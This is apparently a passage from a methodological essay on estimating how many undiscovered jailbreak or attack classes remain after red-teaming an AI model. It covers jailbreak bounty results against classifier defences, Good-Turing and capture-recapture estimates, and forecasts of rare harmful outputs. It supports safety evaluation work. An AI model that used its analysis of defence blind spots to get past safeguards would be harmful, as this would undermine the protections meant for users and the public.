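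Here too, the comparison depends on whether effort is measured in hours or queries. The exchange classifier and the two-stage system have practically the same discovery rate per query, but the two-stage system looks weaker when measured in hours because successful participants reported spending less time against it on average.

Anthropic also changed the rules before it tested the two-stage and production systems. It gave participants access that used up no credits, replaced four of the eight questions, and let people practise on the old questions with access to the grading criteria. It raised the rewards for universal attacks and lowered the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions. Free access could lower the rate per query even if the defence had not improved, because people have less reason to limit their queries. Practice could raise the rate. Lower rewards for partial success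 could discourage people from submitting an attack that works on only six questions, although such an attack still counts as high-risk.

Whether an attack counts as universal also depends on the cut-off for success. The one high-risk attack on the production system worked on six or seven of the eight questions, so it was not universal by the standard that requires all eight. Cunningham and colleagues also give an older definition that requires only a majority of the questions, and the attack seems to meet it.

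The published figures are totals for four different defences and don't date each discovery, so they don't give a discovery curve for any single target. A falling rate doesn't show that attackers were running out of ideas against any of these defences, because we would also expect the rate to fall if the defences improved. The count for the two-stage system also excludes universal jailbreaks that experts found outside the bounty, using automated tools and considerable effort.

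### Whether software flaws run out

Ordinary software has much longer records of discovery. It is also a steadier target, because all of a version's original flaws are present at release. The records count individual flaws instead of attack classes, but researchers can still use them to test whether searching depletes the supply of undiscovered flaws.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla reasoned that if it does, people should find flaws in any given version more and more slowly. His simplest model makes the rate of discovery proportional to the number of flaws left:

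rate at time t = N × b × e^(−bt)

N is the total number of flaws, and b determines how quickly people find them. If discoveries slow down in this way, an analyst can fit the curve and estimate N, which includes flaws nobody has found yet. If they don't slow down, the data place no limit on N.

Rescorla used the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a vulnerability index run by NIST, to test whether the rate of vulnerability discovery falls over time. He first looked at Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which each had between 39 and 111 known vulnerabilities. He fitted straight lines and exponential curves to the data and found no significant decline for any of the four programs. He then grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for those introduced in 1999.

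Rescorla pooled all 1,391 vulnerabilities that he could date and found that discoveries fell with age. The fitted curve gave a total of 1,521, which would leave only 130 to be found. But he regarded this result as biased towards depletion. Many of the programs were only a few years old, so nobody could yet have found a ten-year-old flaw in them, and the resulting shortage of old flaws looked like depletion. Even with this bias, he estimated the half-life of a vulnerability at about two and a half years, and he could not rule out that there was no depletion at all.

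He also repeated the analysis with only the vulnerabilities that ICAT rated as highly severe. These declined slightly more slowly than the rest. This is one old dataset, but it does not support the idea that searchers find the most dangerous flaws first, leaving only mild ones.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), reached a different conclusion about OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years and traced each one through the source code to find when it was introduced, which gave them much better dates than ICAT could. Of the 140, 87 were already in the May 1998 release, the first version they studied.

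Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The decline became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year, which is a long wait for anyone testing an AI model that its developer will soon replace.

Ozment and Schechter then tried seven models of how discoveries slow down, and only one both fitted the data and predicted the next discovery acceptably well. In that model, the expected rate fell from one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days by the end. Despite this significant decline, the model estimated that people had found only 67.6% of the original flaws, which would leave about 40 undiscovered.

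The two studies' figures are closer than their conclusions. Rescorla's best case was a half-life of about two and a half years, and Ozment and Schechter estimated a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years for the original OpenBSD flaws. In both cases, any depletion appears to have been slow.

Neither study could measure how much effort went into finding vulnerabilities. Ozment and Schechter point out that vulnerability reports don't record how many people were looking, for how long or with what skill. Rescorla's only measure of effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, which was what he was trying to explain. If people lost interest in the original OpenBSD code, reports would have fallen even if many flaws remained.

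Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla and found that the number of people contributing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. So fewer fixes could mean that flaws were getting scarce or that fewer people were working on them.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and also concluded that the system had become more secure. Their data include 114 vulnerabilities found after the earlier study, or about eight a year, compared with about 20 a year before. Some of the 114 may be in newer code, so the count doesn't show how many of the original flaws had remained. They also report a fall in residual vulnerabilities, which are flaws present in a release but found only later. That measure favours recent releases, because people have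 had less time to find the flaws in them.

The software studies also show why a slowdown in the discovery of individual flaws may not last. Rescorla considered the possibility that after someone discovers a new class of flaw, other people quickly find the easy examples, and the rate then drops until the next new class appears. He did not have enough data to analyse each class separately. Ozment and Schechter counted closely related flaws found within a few days of each other as one, so that a burst of reports from a single new idea would not look like many independent discoveries. This method could not predict when the next new idea would come.

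## Forecasting what the same search will find next

If a red team keeps drawing attacks from the same source in the same way, it can use the number of classes it has seen only once or twice to estimate how often new ones will appear. Ecologists have long used such forecasts to decide whether a second expedition is worth the trouble. The method cannot predict when someone will have a new idea for an attack.

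### Estimating the missing mass

Take the earlier example of 200 successful attacks, where f1 = 6, f2 = 3 and, for classes seen three times, f3 = 2. Now remove one attack at random and check whether its class still appears among the other 199. It does unless the attack was a singleton, and six of the 200 were. An attack added to 199 others would therefore have been new about 3% of the time. The team is in almost the same position before its next attack, so

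missing mass ≈ f1 / n = 6 / 200 = 3%

where n is the number of attacks. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, so it is known as the Good-Turing estimate.

If each attack belongs to a given class with probability p, the team misses that class in n attacks with probability (1 − p)^n, so the class adds p(1 − p)^n to the expected missing mass. It is a singleton with probability n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is the class's contribution to the expected missing mass after n − 1 attacks. On average, the estimate therefore equals the expected missing mass one attack earlier, which makes it slightly too high, by about 0.015 percentage points here.

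The 3% is also the slope at the end of the averaged discovery curve, because removing a random attack has a 6/200 chance of eliminating a class. A plateau on that curve is therefore the same observation as a low Good-Turing estimate.

The same reasoning applies to a defence that may need several examples of a class. The share of future attacks that come from classes seen exactly r times is about (r + 1) × f(r+1) / n. In the example, this is 3% each for classes seen once and classes seen twice. Including unseen classes, about 9% of future attacks would belong to classes for which the team has fewer than three examples. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies a threshold of this kind to deployed machine-learning systems.

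### How uncertain the 3% is

In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) recommend f1/n to software developers as a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.09% and the true missing mass averaged 7.65%. The estimate was still too low in 43% of samples.

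For large samples, the standard error is about √(f1 + 2·f2) / n. In the example, that is 1.7 percentage points, which gives a rough 95% range of zero to 6.4%. Six singletons are very few for a large-sample approximation.

A guarantee that holds for any set of class probabilities is much weaker. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a standard bound, under which the missing mass exceeds its expected value by more than ε with probability at most e^(−ε²n). For 200 attacks and 95% confidence, ε is 12 percentage points. The number of singletons also varies by chance, and allowing for that with another standard inequality raises the upper limit on the missing mass to about 36%. The team would need roughly 24,000 attacks to reduce the margin to three points. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) found that guaranteed intervals were much wider than approximate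 ones, and some covered the whole range from zero to one.

Very small missing masses are even harder to estimate. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that, without some assumption about the source, the estimate's relative error may not shrink even as the sample grows. So a team may be unable to tell a missing mass of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000, a difference that matters a lot if attackers make millions of attempts.

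### What the 200 attacks have to be

All these calculations assume that the attacks are independent draws from a source that does not change. *NOVA* (2026), which studies discovery by AI systems, therefore applies the Good-Turing estimate only to another sample from the current generator. If the team switches to a new attacking model, the estimate still applies only to the old one.

Red teams often break the independence assumption by rewording attacks that work. Suppose the team follows each of the 200 attacks with one trivial rewording and records both. It now has 400 attacks and no singletons, so the estimated missing mass drops from 3% to zero, although the team has learned nothing about the classes it hasn't found.

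Removing duplicates causes the opposite error. If a bug bounty keeps only the first report of each class, every class in its records is a singleton and the estimate is 100%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make the same point about bug trackers, which often hold one entry per bug no matter how many users encountered it.

A better approach is to use a unit that is closer to independent. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, points out that butterflies of the same species tend to cluster, so days of collecting are more plausibly independent than individual butterflies. A red team could similarly record which classes succeeded in each tester's session. However, the worst-case error grows in proportion to the number of classes that one session can contain, and nobody yet has a satisfactory way to calculate prediction intervals for such data.

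The team also has to state whether its estimate is per success or per attempt. If its 200 successes took 10,000 attempts, the chance of a new class is 3% per success but only 0.06% per attempt.

### Residual risk in software testing

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these methods to fuzzing, a kind of automated software testing in which a program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs and checks whether any of them crash the software. Böhme treats each input as a captured animal and the path the input takes through the code as the animal's species.

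He ran the popular fuzzer AFL for a week on a widely used image library. After 12 hours, it had generated 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of finding a new path was about seven in a million per input. After 24 hours, it had generated 124.8 million inputs and 95 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance had fallen to less than one in a million.

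Someone judging by the time since the last discovery could easily have concluded the opposite. At 12 hours, AFL had gone almost 18 minutes without finding a new path, while at 24 hours it had found one 31 seconds earlier. Böhme found that this time could change by up to four orders of magnitude within seconds. Red teams use a similarly erratic measure when they judge a plateau by how long they have gone without finding a new attack class.

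AFL found no crashes in the library. Any crash would have counted as a new species, so the next input cannot be more likely to cause a crash than to belong to a new species. Böhme therefore uses f1/n as an estimated upper limit on the chance of a crash, which he calls residual risk. This limit applies to a single input. AFL was generating over 1,400 inputs a second, so "less than one in a million" still meant a new path about every 15 minutes.

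The limit also covers only inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files and its rules for altering them. A flaw outside that range could never become a singleton, however long AFL ran. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas distinguish f1/n for a fuzzer from f1/n for a population of users, since only the second estimates how many people will encounter an unseen bug. A red team's 3% is closer to the fuzzer's figure because it describes the team's own next attack, and criminals may favour quite different classes.

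Böhme also forecast how much of the library's code AFL would reach. Eight of his eleven forecasts were within one percentage point. The least accurate forecast was an early one. AFL had reached 70.5% of the code after ten minutes, and Böhme forecast that it would reach 71.7% five minutes later. It reached 83.3%, a jump he attributes to AFL's use of earlier results to choose new inputs.

### Forecasting the next 100 attacks

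Good-Turing estimates the chance that the next attack found will belong to a new class. To forecast over a longer period, the team has to allow for this chance falling as they find new classes.

Suppose a class turns up λ times on average in the original sample. The team misses it with probability of about e^(−λ). If the next period has t times as many attacks, the chance of missing the class at first and then finding it is

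e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−tλ)) = e^(−λ) × (tλ − t²λ²/2 + t³λ³/6 − …)

The chance of seeing the class exactly i times in the original sample is e^(−λ) × λ^i / i!, and these are the terms on the right, multiplied by powers of t. Adding up over all classes therefore gives a forecast that uses only the counts the team already has:

new classes ≈ t·f1 − t²·f2 + t³·f3 − …

Good and the mathematician George Toulmin published this formula in 1956. For 100 more attacks, t = 0.5, so the forecast is 3 − 0.75 + 0.25 = 2.5 new classes. The 19 common classes change the forecast by less than 0.1. For comparison, the second hundred of the original attacks added about four classes on average.

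In the classic example, the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times and so on. In *Estimating the number of unseen species*, Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015) estimate that another two years would yield 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75 new species.

Eriksson derived prediction intervals for such forecasts when t is at most 1. His formula, which is designed for much larger samples, gives a 95% interval of roughly zero to six new classes for the next 100 attacks. Finding six new classes would therefore be consistent with the forecast, and finding none would not show that the search was exhausted.

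### Where the forecast breaks down

For another 200 attacks, t = 1, so each class in the sample adds one to the forecast if its count is odd and subtracts one if it is even. The table doesn't give exact counts for the 19 common classes, so the forecast could be anything from −14 to 22. It makes no sense for the forecast to depend so heavily on these counts, because whether a common class appeared nine or ten times is almost no evidence about undiscovered classes.

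For another 1,000 attacks, t = 5. The first three terms are 30, −75 and 250, and a class seen eight times contributes −390,625. The formula is still right on average in theory, but its estimates vary too much around that average to be useful.

Orlitsky and colleagues cut the series off at a random point and average over many possible cut-offs, which cancels much of the error. They prove that this gives accurate forecasts for values of t up to about the logarithm of n, and that no method can do substantially better for every possible set of class probabilities. This limit is severe because doubling the largest usable t requires squaring the sample size, which for this team would mean 40,000 attacks instead of 200.

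The team also cannot use log 200, about 5.3, as a safe value of t, because the theorem leaves out a constant factor. If we ignore that factor, the best of the paper's error bounds for n = 200 and t = 5 is about 0.20. On the same scale, always predicting 500 new classes, regardless of the data, would have a worst-case error of 0.25.

*Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) shows that accuracy improves more slowly with additional data once t passes 1. To halve the worst-case error, a team would need four times as many attacks when t is at most 1 and about 64 times as many when t = 5.

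Forecasting is difficult because rare classes look alike in a small sample. The table below compares three ways the example could continue. The missing 3% consists of six classes at 0.5% each in the first case and 30,000 classes at one in a million each in the second. The third case assumes that the number of classes grows as a power of the number of attacks, a formula Eriksson recommends for distant forecasts.

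| Further attacks | Six unseen classes | 30,000 unseen classes | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 30 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 299 | 36 |

The forecasts for the next 100 attacks are so close that running those attacks could hardly show which forecast is better. For the next 10,000 attacks, the forecasts differ by a factor of 50. The power law gives a plausible number however far ahead it is extended, but only because it assumes an answer to the question that the sample leaves open. It also implies that new classes never run out.

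Eriksson distinguishes estimating a total ("how much could one discover?") from forecasting ("how much will we discover?"). The six and the 30,000 in the table are estimates of the total, and 200 attacks from one source provide little evidence about which is closer to the truth.

### When nothing new turns up

If a red team makes n independent attempts and none succeeds, the estimated success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. An attack with success probability p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 3/n. This bound is called the rule of three, and doctors use it for complications that have not yet occurred in a trial.

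Deciding what counts as an attempt is hard. In the bounty that Cunningham and colleagues describe, participants made 198,000 queries, and nobody found an attack on the production system that worked on all eight questions. If the queries were independent, the rule of three would limit the success rate to about one in 66,000. The queries probably weren't independent, so it may be better to count each participant as one attempt. With 50 participants, the limit would be about 6% per participant.

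The rule also works for a run of attacks that finds no new class. After 50 such attacks, the missing mass at the start of the run was probably no more than 6%. This holds only if the team decided in advance which 50 attacks to count. If it instead keeps going until 50 in a row find no new class, it will eventually get such a run by luck. With a missing mass of 8%, spread over so many tiny classes that it hardly shrinks, this would take about 800 attacks on average, and the team would then report a limit of 6%, which is too low.

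A team may also want to know how common an unseen class could be. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, call the probability of the most common unseen class the maximum unseen probability. If there are M possible classes, each with its own chance of appearing in a session, the rule-of-three limit becomes log(M/0.05)/n after n sessions. For 1,000 sessions, the limit rises from 0.3% for one class to about 0.9% for 500 classes, because the team has more chances to miss one.

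In the 200-attack example, where each attack belongs to exactly one class, the team can calculate an upper limit on the share of any unseen class without knowing M. At most 31 classes can each account for more than 3.2% of attacks, because the shares cannot add up to more than 100%. The chance of missing a given one of these classes in 200 attacks is at most 0.15%, so the chance of missing at least one is at most 31 × 0.15%, which is less than 5%. So with 95% confidence, no unseen class accounts for more than 3.2% of attacks. Lowering this limit to 1% would take about 760 attacks.

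The guaranteed limit on the total missing mass, by contrast, was 36%. A low maximum for any single unseen class is easier to establish than a low total because it is a weaker claim. In this setting, a low total rules out a common unseen class, but many rare unseen classes can add up to a large total. For example, if 300 unseen classes each account for 0.1% of attacks, the maximum is only 0.1%, but the next attack has a 30% chance of belonging to an unseen class.

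The simple limit fails when one session can reveal any number of classes, since the shares can then add up to far more than 100%. Colombi and colleagues prove that no useful limit based on the sample size alone is valid in that setting, so they also use the average number of classes per session. They found that stopping rules based on the maximum held up well when errors created spurious rare classes, whereas rules based on coverage could stop too early or require far more sampling. Red teams add a spurious singleton whenever they mistake a repeat attack for a new class.

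A team can set a low limit on how common any unseen attack class could be, even if discoveries never plateau. Colombi and colleagues applied their method to tumour mutations, where the discovery curves for four cancers were still rising almost in a straight line. They could nevertheless conclude that every unseen mutation occurred in fewer than 5% of patients, and for breast cancer the limit was close to 1%.

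### Forecasting the worst attack

A developer may test thousands of prompts and then receive billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast from the smaller number to the larger by measuring how close each tested prompt comes to being a successful attack. Their method predicts how dangerous the worst single prompt will be, but it doesn't address attack classes.

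It works as follows:

1. For each test prompt, estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one response to it shows the harmful behaviour. This can be tiny but above zero for a prompt that the model nearly always refuses.
2. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect roughly a straight line.
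4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n would exceed. This is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

Jones and colleagues report that, across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were very small, so the absolute errors were small too. The method was too optimistic in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

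Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because calculating it takes little computation. In a smaller test that sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and both sets of prompts came from the same source. The attackers did not adapt to the model's replies, though Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may.

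*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the method can fail even if the source stays the same. It works only if the straight line continues far beyond the test data and the test set includes the kinds of prompt that will turn out to be worst. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is of a particularly dangerous kind. A test set of 900 prompts has a 91% chance of containing none of them, while 90,000 prompts in deployment would contain about nine. If the test set contained none, the line would describe only the safer kinds, and the forecast would be too low.

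They tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the chance that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In an example chosen to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a set of only 2,050. To reduce such errors, they propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line more closely. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60. But they also note that if a model's behaviour on common prompts is a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast based only on common prompts can succeed.

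*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the chance of a harmful response, an input to such forecasts, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method is to sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correct for the difference. Harmless-looking changes to a question's wording could alter the chance of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so one measurement per question is not enough.

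They also forecast the worst case for unseen prompts accurately, but this was a fairly easy test. They had 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions and put a random 30% of the prompts into the evaluation set. The chance that a given question had no rewording in that set was about one in 7,500. The test therefore shows only that the method can forecast the worst case for new prompts of familiar kinds.

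*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) forecasts what happens when an attacker makes many attempts at each harmful request. It fits a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, to the success rates from a small number of attempts and extrapolates. Like the power-law forecast for classes, this extrapolation depends on an assumption about the shape of the data.

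### What the team can claim

The red team with 200 attacks could reasonably write: "If we continue in the same way against the same model, we expect two or three new classes in our next 100 successful attacks, and probably no more than six." It could add that about 3% of the attacks its search now produces belong to classes it has not yet seen, with a rough upper limit of 6%. Both estimates assume that the attacks are close to independent, and the team should publish f1, f2 and f3 so that others can check the arithmetic.

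If the next attack has a 3% chance of belonging to a new class, the red team can expect at most about 30 new classes from 1,000 more attacks, because later attacks cannot be more likely to be new than the next one. The team has no good basis for choosing a lower number.

The team can also test whether its source of attacks has been steady. It would take the first 100 attacks in order of arrival, forecast the number of new classes in the second 100, and compare the forecast with the actual number. A large error would suggest that the testers had changed their methods or were copying one another's successes. In that case, the team should not use all 200 attacks to forecast the next 100, even if the curve looks flat.

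## Estimating how many classes remain from the overlap between red teams

A forecast covers only what one team's search will find next. To estimate how many classes exist, an analyst can compare the lists of two teams that searched separately. The first team missed any class that appears only on the second team's list, even if the first team's discovery curve had gone flat.

Ecologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and check how many of the next catch carry marks. The method works well if the second catch is independent of the first. But red teams tend to find the same easy classes and miss the same hard ones, which makes the estimate too low.

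### Two teams and their overlap

Suppose team A finds 18 attack classes on a model and team B finds 15, with nine classes on both lists. B found nine of A's 18 classes, or half. If A's classes are typical of all classes, B found about half of those too. B's 15 classes would then be half of the total, which makes the total about 30:

N = n1 × n2 / m = 18 × 15 / 9 = 30

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total number of classes is n1 × n2 / m, where n1 and n2 are the numbers of classes the two teams found and m is the number that both found. For teams that found 18 and 15 classes, with 9 in common, the estimate is 18 × 15 / 9 = 30. Together the teams found 18 + 15 − 9 = 24 different classes, so about six remain.

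The estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small, because an overlap that is one too low raises the result by more than an overlap that is one too high reduces it. Chapman's correction adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 19 × 16 / 10 − 1 = 29.4

The correction makes little difference here, but it can matter more in other cases. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015), a column on measuring software security, gives the example of catching and marking 41 frogs, then catching 62, six of which carry marks. The simple formula gives an estimate of 424 frogs in total, and Chapman's gives 377.

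The usual standard error of the estimate from the two red teams is about 3.9 classes, so a 95% interval for the total runs from the 24 already found to about 37. Even if every assumption holds, between zero and about 13 classes could remain.

### What the estimate assumes

Geer lists the assumptions for frogs, and they translate fairly directly to red teams:

1. Both teams attack the same version of the model with the same access, and nobody fixes anything in between.
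2. Neither team's discoveries influence what the other finds.
3. At least one of the teams is equally likely to find every class.
4. The analyst can tell when both teams have found the same class.

Small matching errors, which violate the fourth assumption, change the estimate a lot. If the analyst fails to match three of the nine shared classes, the overlap drops to six, the estimated total rises to 45, and 18 classes seem to remain. If the analyst wrongly matches three extra pairs, the total falls to 22.5 and only one or two seem to remain. Errors of this size are likely if each team sorts its own attacks, since the two experts in the study by Iyer and colleagues chose the same leaf only about 70% of the time.

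*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) measured this effect while using capture-recapture to count actions missing from AI agents' logs. In one simulated environment, the 95% interval contained the true number about 95% of the time when records carried exact identifiers, but only 40% of the time when records were matched by what the action did. Attack classes have no exact identifiers, so the best substitute is for the same people to sort both teams' attacks without knowing which team found each one.

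Two lists can also have nothing in common. In the grid that Iyer and colleagues drew up, HarmBench reaches four cells and the two agent benchmarks reach two others. The simple formula then divides by zero, and Chapman's gives 5 × 3 − 1 = 14 cells. Neither result is a usable estimate, because the benchmarks' builders set out to test different things. The figure of 14 is also too low, since 19 cells contain at least one known attack.

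### How easy classes hide hard ones

The third assumption is the least realistic for attacks. Suppose a model has 20 easy classes, each of which a team finds with probability 0.8, and 40 hard ones, each of which a team finds with probability 0.05. The teams work independently and are equally skilled. On average, they find:

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes that exist | 20 | 40 | 60 |
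| Found by team A | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Found by team B | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Found by both | 12.8 | 0.1 | 12.9 |
| Found by neither | 0.8 | 36.1 | 36.9 |

The estimated total is 18 × 18 / 12.9, or about 25 classes. The teams have found about 23 between them, so they would conclude that two remain, when 37 actually do. The large overlap would also make the estimate look precise, because with 13 shared classes the 95% interval would extend only to about 28.

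In general, the estimate comes out near

N × (A's average chance × B's average chance) / (average chance that both find a class)

In the example, the estimate is 60 × 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.215 ≈ 25. The estimate is too low when classes that are easier for one team tend to be easier for the other, and too high when the teams have opposite strengths. If team B instead found each easy class with probability 0.05 and each hard one with probability 0.8, the expected overlap would be 2.4 classes and the estimate about 250.

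Shared playbooks have the same effect as unequal difficulty. Suppose both teams follow a published guide that covers 15 of the 60 classes, and both find all 15. Each team also finds each of the other 45 with probability 0.1. The teams then find 19.5 classes each on average, with about 15.5 in common, and the estimate is again about 25. The shared guide alone causes this underestimate, since the classes outside it are all equally hard to find and the teams never communicate.

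Two AI models show how large this error can be in practice. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave eight models 265 real code changes, each containing one known vulnerability. GPT-6 sol found 202 of the vulnerabilities and GPT-5.6 sol found 148, with 144 in common. An analyst who knew only these three numbers would calculate

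202 × 148 / 144 ≈ 208

The two models found 206 between them, and both missed another 59. The estimate from their overlap would have been that about two remained, with a standard error of about 1.5, so the confidence interval would not have come close to the true total.

Using more models reduces the number of vulnerabilities missed, but it does not make the models' errors independent. Twenty-three vulnerabilities escaped all eight models. If each model had missed vulnerabilities at its overall rate, independently of the others, the chance of even one escaping all eight would have been about 5%. These are individual flaws in code, not classes of attack, and someone eventually found all of them. Flaws that nobody has found yet may be even harder to find.

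*PROBE* (2026) also compares AI bug finders with one another, grouping bugs by how many of nine GPT-5.6 Luna runs had found them. Another model found 5% of the bugs that no run had found and 87% of those that all nine had. If the models' discoveries had been unrelated within each category of bug, it would have found between 12% and 17% of every group. For the typical type of bug, the share of another run's bugs that a GPT-5.6 Luna run found was about six times the share it found of the bugs in a human reference set. Two AI red teams may therefore agree closely and still miss much of what a person would find.

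### What software engineers tried

Software engineers have faced this problem too. Geer describes a 1993 paper by Vander Wiel and Votta, who wanted to estimate how many faults remained in a software design after several people had reviewed it. They could not control how hard real faults were to find, so they used simulations to see how much less accurate the estimates became when faults varied in difficulty and reviewers varied in skill.

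Vander Wiel and Votta recommended grouping faults of similar difficulty and making a separate estimate for each group. In the example with 60 classes, average counts give the correct totals, with 16 × 16 / 12.8 = 20 easy classes and 2 × 2 / 0.1 = 40 hard ones. But an average overlap of 0.1 means that the two teams share no hard class about 90% of the time, and the simple formula then gives no answer. Vander Wiel and Votta therefore required groups large enough for more than one reviewer to find some of the same faults. A red team would also have to judge how hard each class was to find, with little evidence about classes it had seen only once.

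A 2004 review by Petersson and colleagues covered a further decade of such work and classified the models by their assumptions. In the standard notation from ecology, M0 assumes that all faults are equally easy to find and all inspectors equally skilled. Mh (h for heterogeneity) lets faults differ in difficulty, Mt (t originally for the time of each trapping session) lets inspectors differ in skill, and Mth allows both. Geer's summary of the review swaps the definitions of Mh and Mt. The distinction matters because the Lincoln-Petersen estimate already allows one team to be better than the other, but fails when classes differ in difficulty, which is the problem Mh addresses.

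Geer knew of nobody who had applied these techniques to undiscovered security vulnerabilities. He proposed hiring three or more independent teams to attack the same system, or having three or more firms analyse the same code.

A third team helps because an analyst can then check whether some pairs of teams overlap more than others and allow for it. The usual approach, a log-linear model, can include a separate dependence for each pair. If it includes all three, its estimate of the unseen classes is

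(found by all three × product of the three "found by one team only" counts) / (product of the three "found by exactly this pair" counts)

Adding a third team with the same strengths to the 60-class example raises the estimate from 25 to about 34, which is still far too low. The model assumes that the dependence between any two teams is the same whether or not the third team found the class, and hard classes violate that assumption too.

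Adding a different kind of searcher may help more than adding another similar one. In Theodoro's main experiment, two logs tended to lose records in the same outages, and the 95% interval estimated from those two alone contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs (he excluded another 23 for technical faults). He then added a record of the system's final state, which missed actions for different reasons, and the interval from his main method contained the true count in 269 of the 277. For red teaming, this suggests pairing an automated attacker with people who have not seen its results, although nobody can be sure in advance that the two will have unrelated blind spots.

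### Reading a falling catch as depletion

Removal estimates need only one team. Geer describes catching and removing frogs from a pond in two hunts of equal length. If the second hunt yields fewer frogs, the supply must be running low, and the size of the drop indicates how many frogs the pond held at the start.

Suppose each hunt catches the same fraction p of the frogs present. The first hunt catches n1 = pN, and the second catches n2 = p(N − n1). Subtracting gives n1 − n2 = p × n1, and therefore

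N = n1² / (n1 − n2)

In his example, the hunts catch 78 and then 57 frogs. The formula gives 78² / 21, or about 290 frogs at the start, of which 155 remain.

A red team can treat each class it finds as removed and count only new classes in each period. A plateau then suggests that few classes remain, but the number of new classes can also fall for other reasons. The team in the earlier example, which lost most of its staff, found 12 new classes in the second month and three in the third. The formula gives 12² / (12 − 3) = 16 classes available at the start of the second month. The team has found 15 of them, so only one seems to remain. But the number of new classes fell only because the team worked fewer hours. It found as many per hour as before, so the record doesn't show that the classes are running out.

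Geer suggests treating software patches as a record of removals. If patches continue at a constant rate, flaws may be too numerous for patching to deplete them. He also regards Ozment and Schechter's study of OpenBSD as closer to a removal estimate than to capture-recapture.

Even if every search takes the same effort, it is still a problem that some classes are harder to find than others. Suppose team A searches the 60-class model twice with the same chances as before. It finds 18 classes the first time and 5.1 new ones the second, so the formula gives 18² / 12.9, or about 25. Two separate teams gave the same estimate. A removal estimate is in effect a capture-recapture estimate with one team doing both searches, and it has the same bias towards classes that are easy to find.

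### A lower bound from one team's record

The statistician Anne Chao took a more modest approach. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, in *Reachable Coverage*, explain that she considered it unreasonable to give a single estimate of the total, since any number of sufficiently rare species could be missing. She proposed estimating a lower bound instead. The version for counts of individuals is called Chao1:

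total ≥ classes found + f1² / (2 × f2)

For the sample of 200 attacks in 30 classes, with f1 = 6 and f2 = 3, this gives 30 + 36/6 = 36, so at least six classes probably remain undiscovered.

The bound follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. If a class turns up λ times on average, its chance of appearing zero times, once or twice is about e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) or λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding up over all classes gives the expected values of f0 (the number of unseen classes), f1 and f2. The inequality then says that

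f1² ≤ f0 × 2 × f2

The two sides are equal only if all classes are equally common. If they differ, more classes are missing than the formula indicates.

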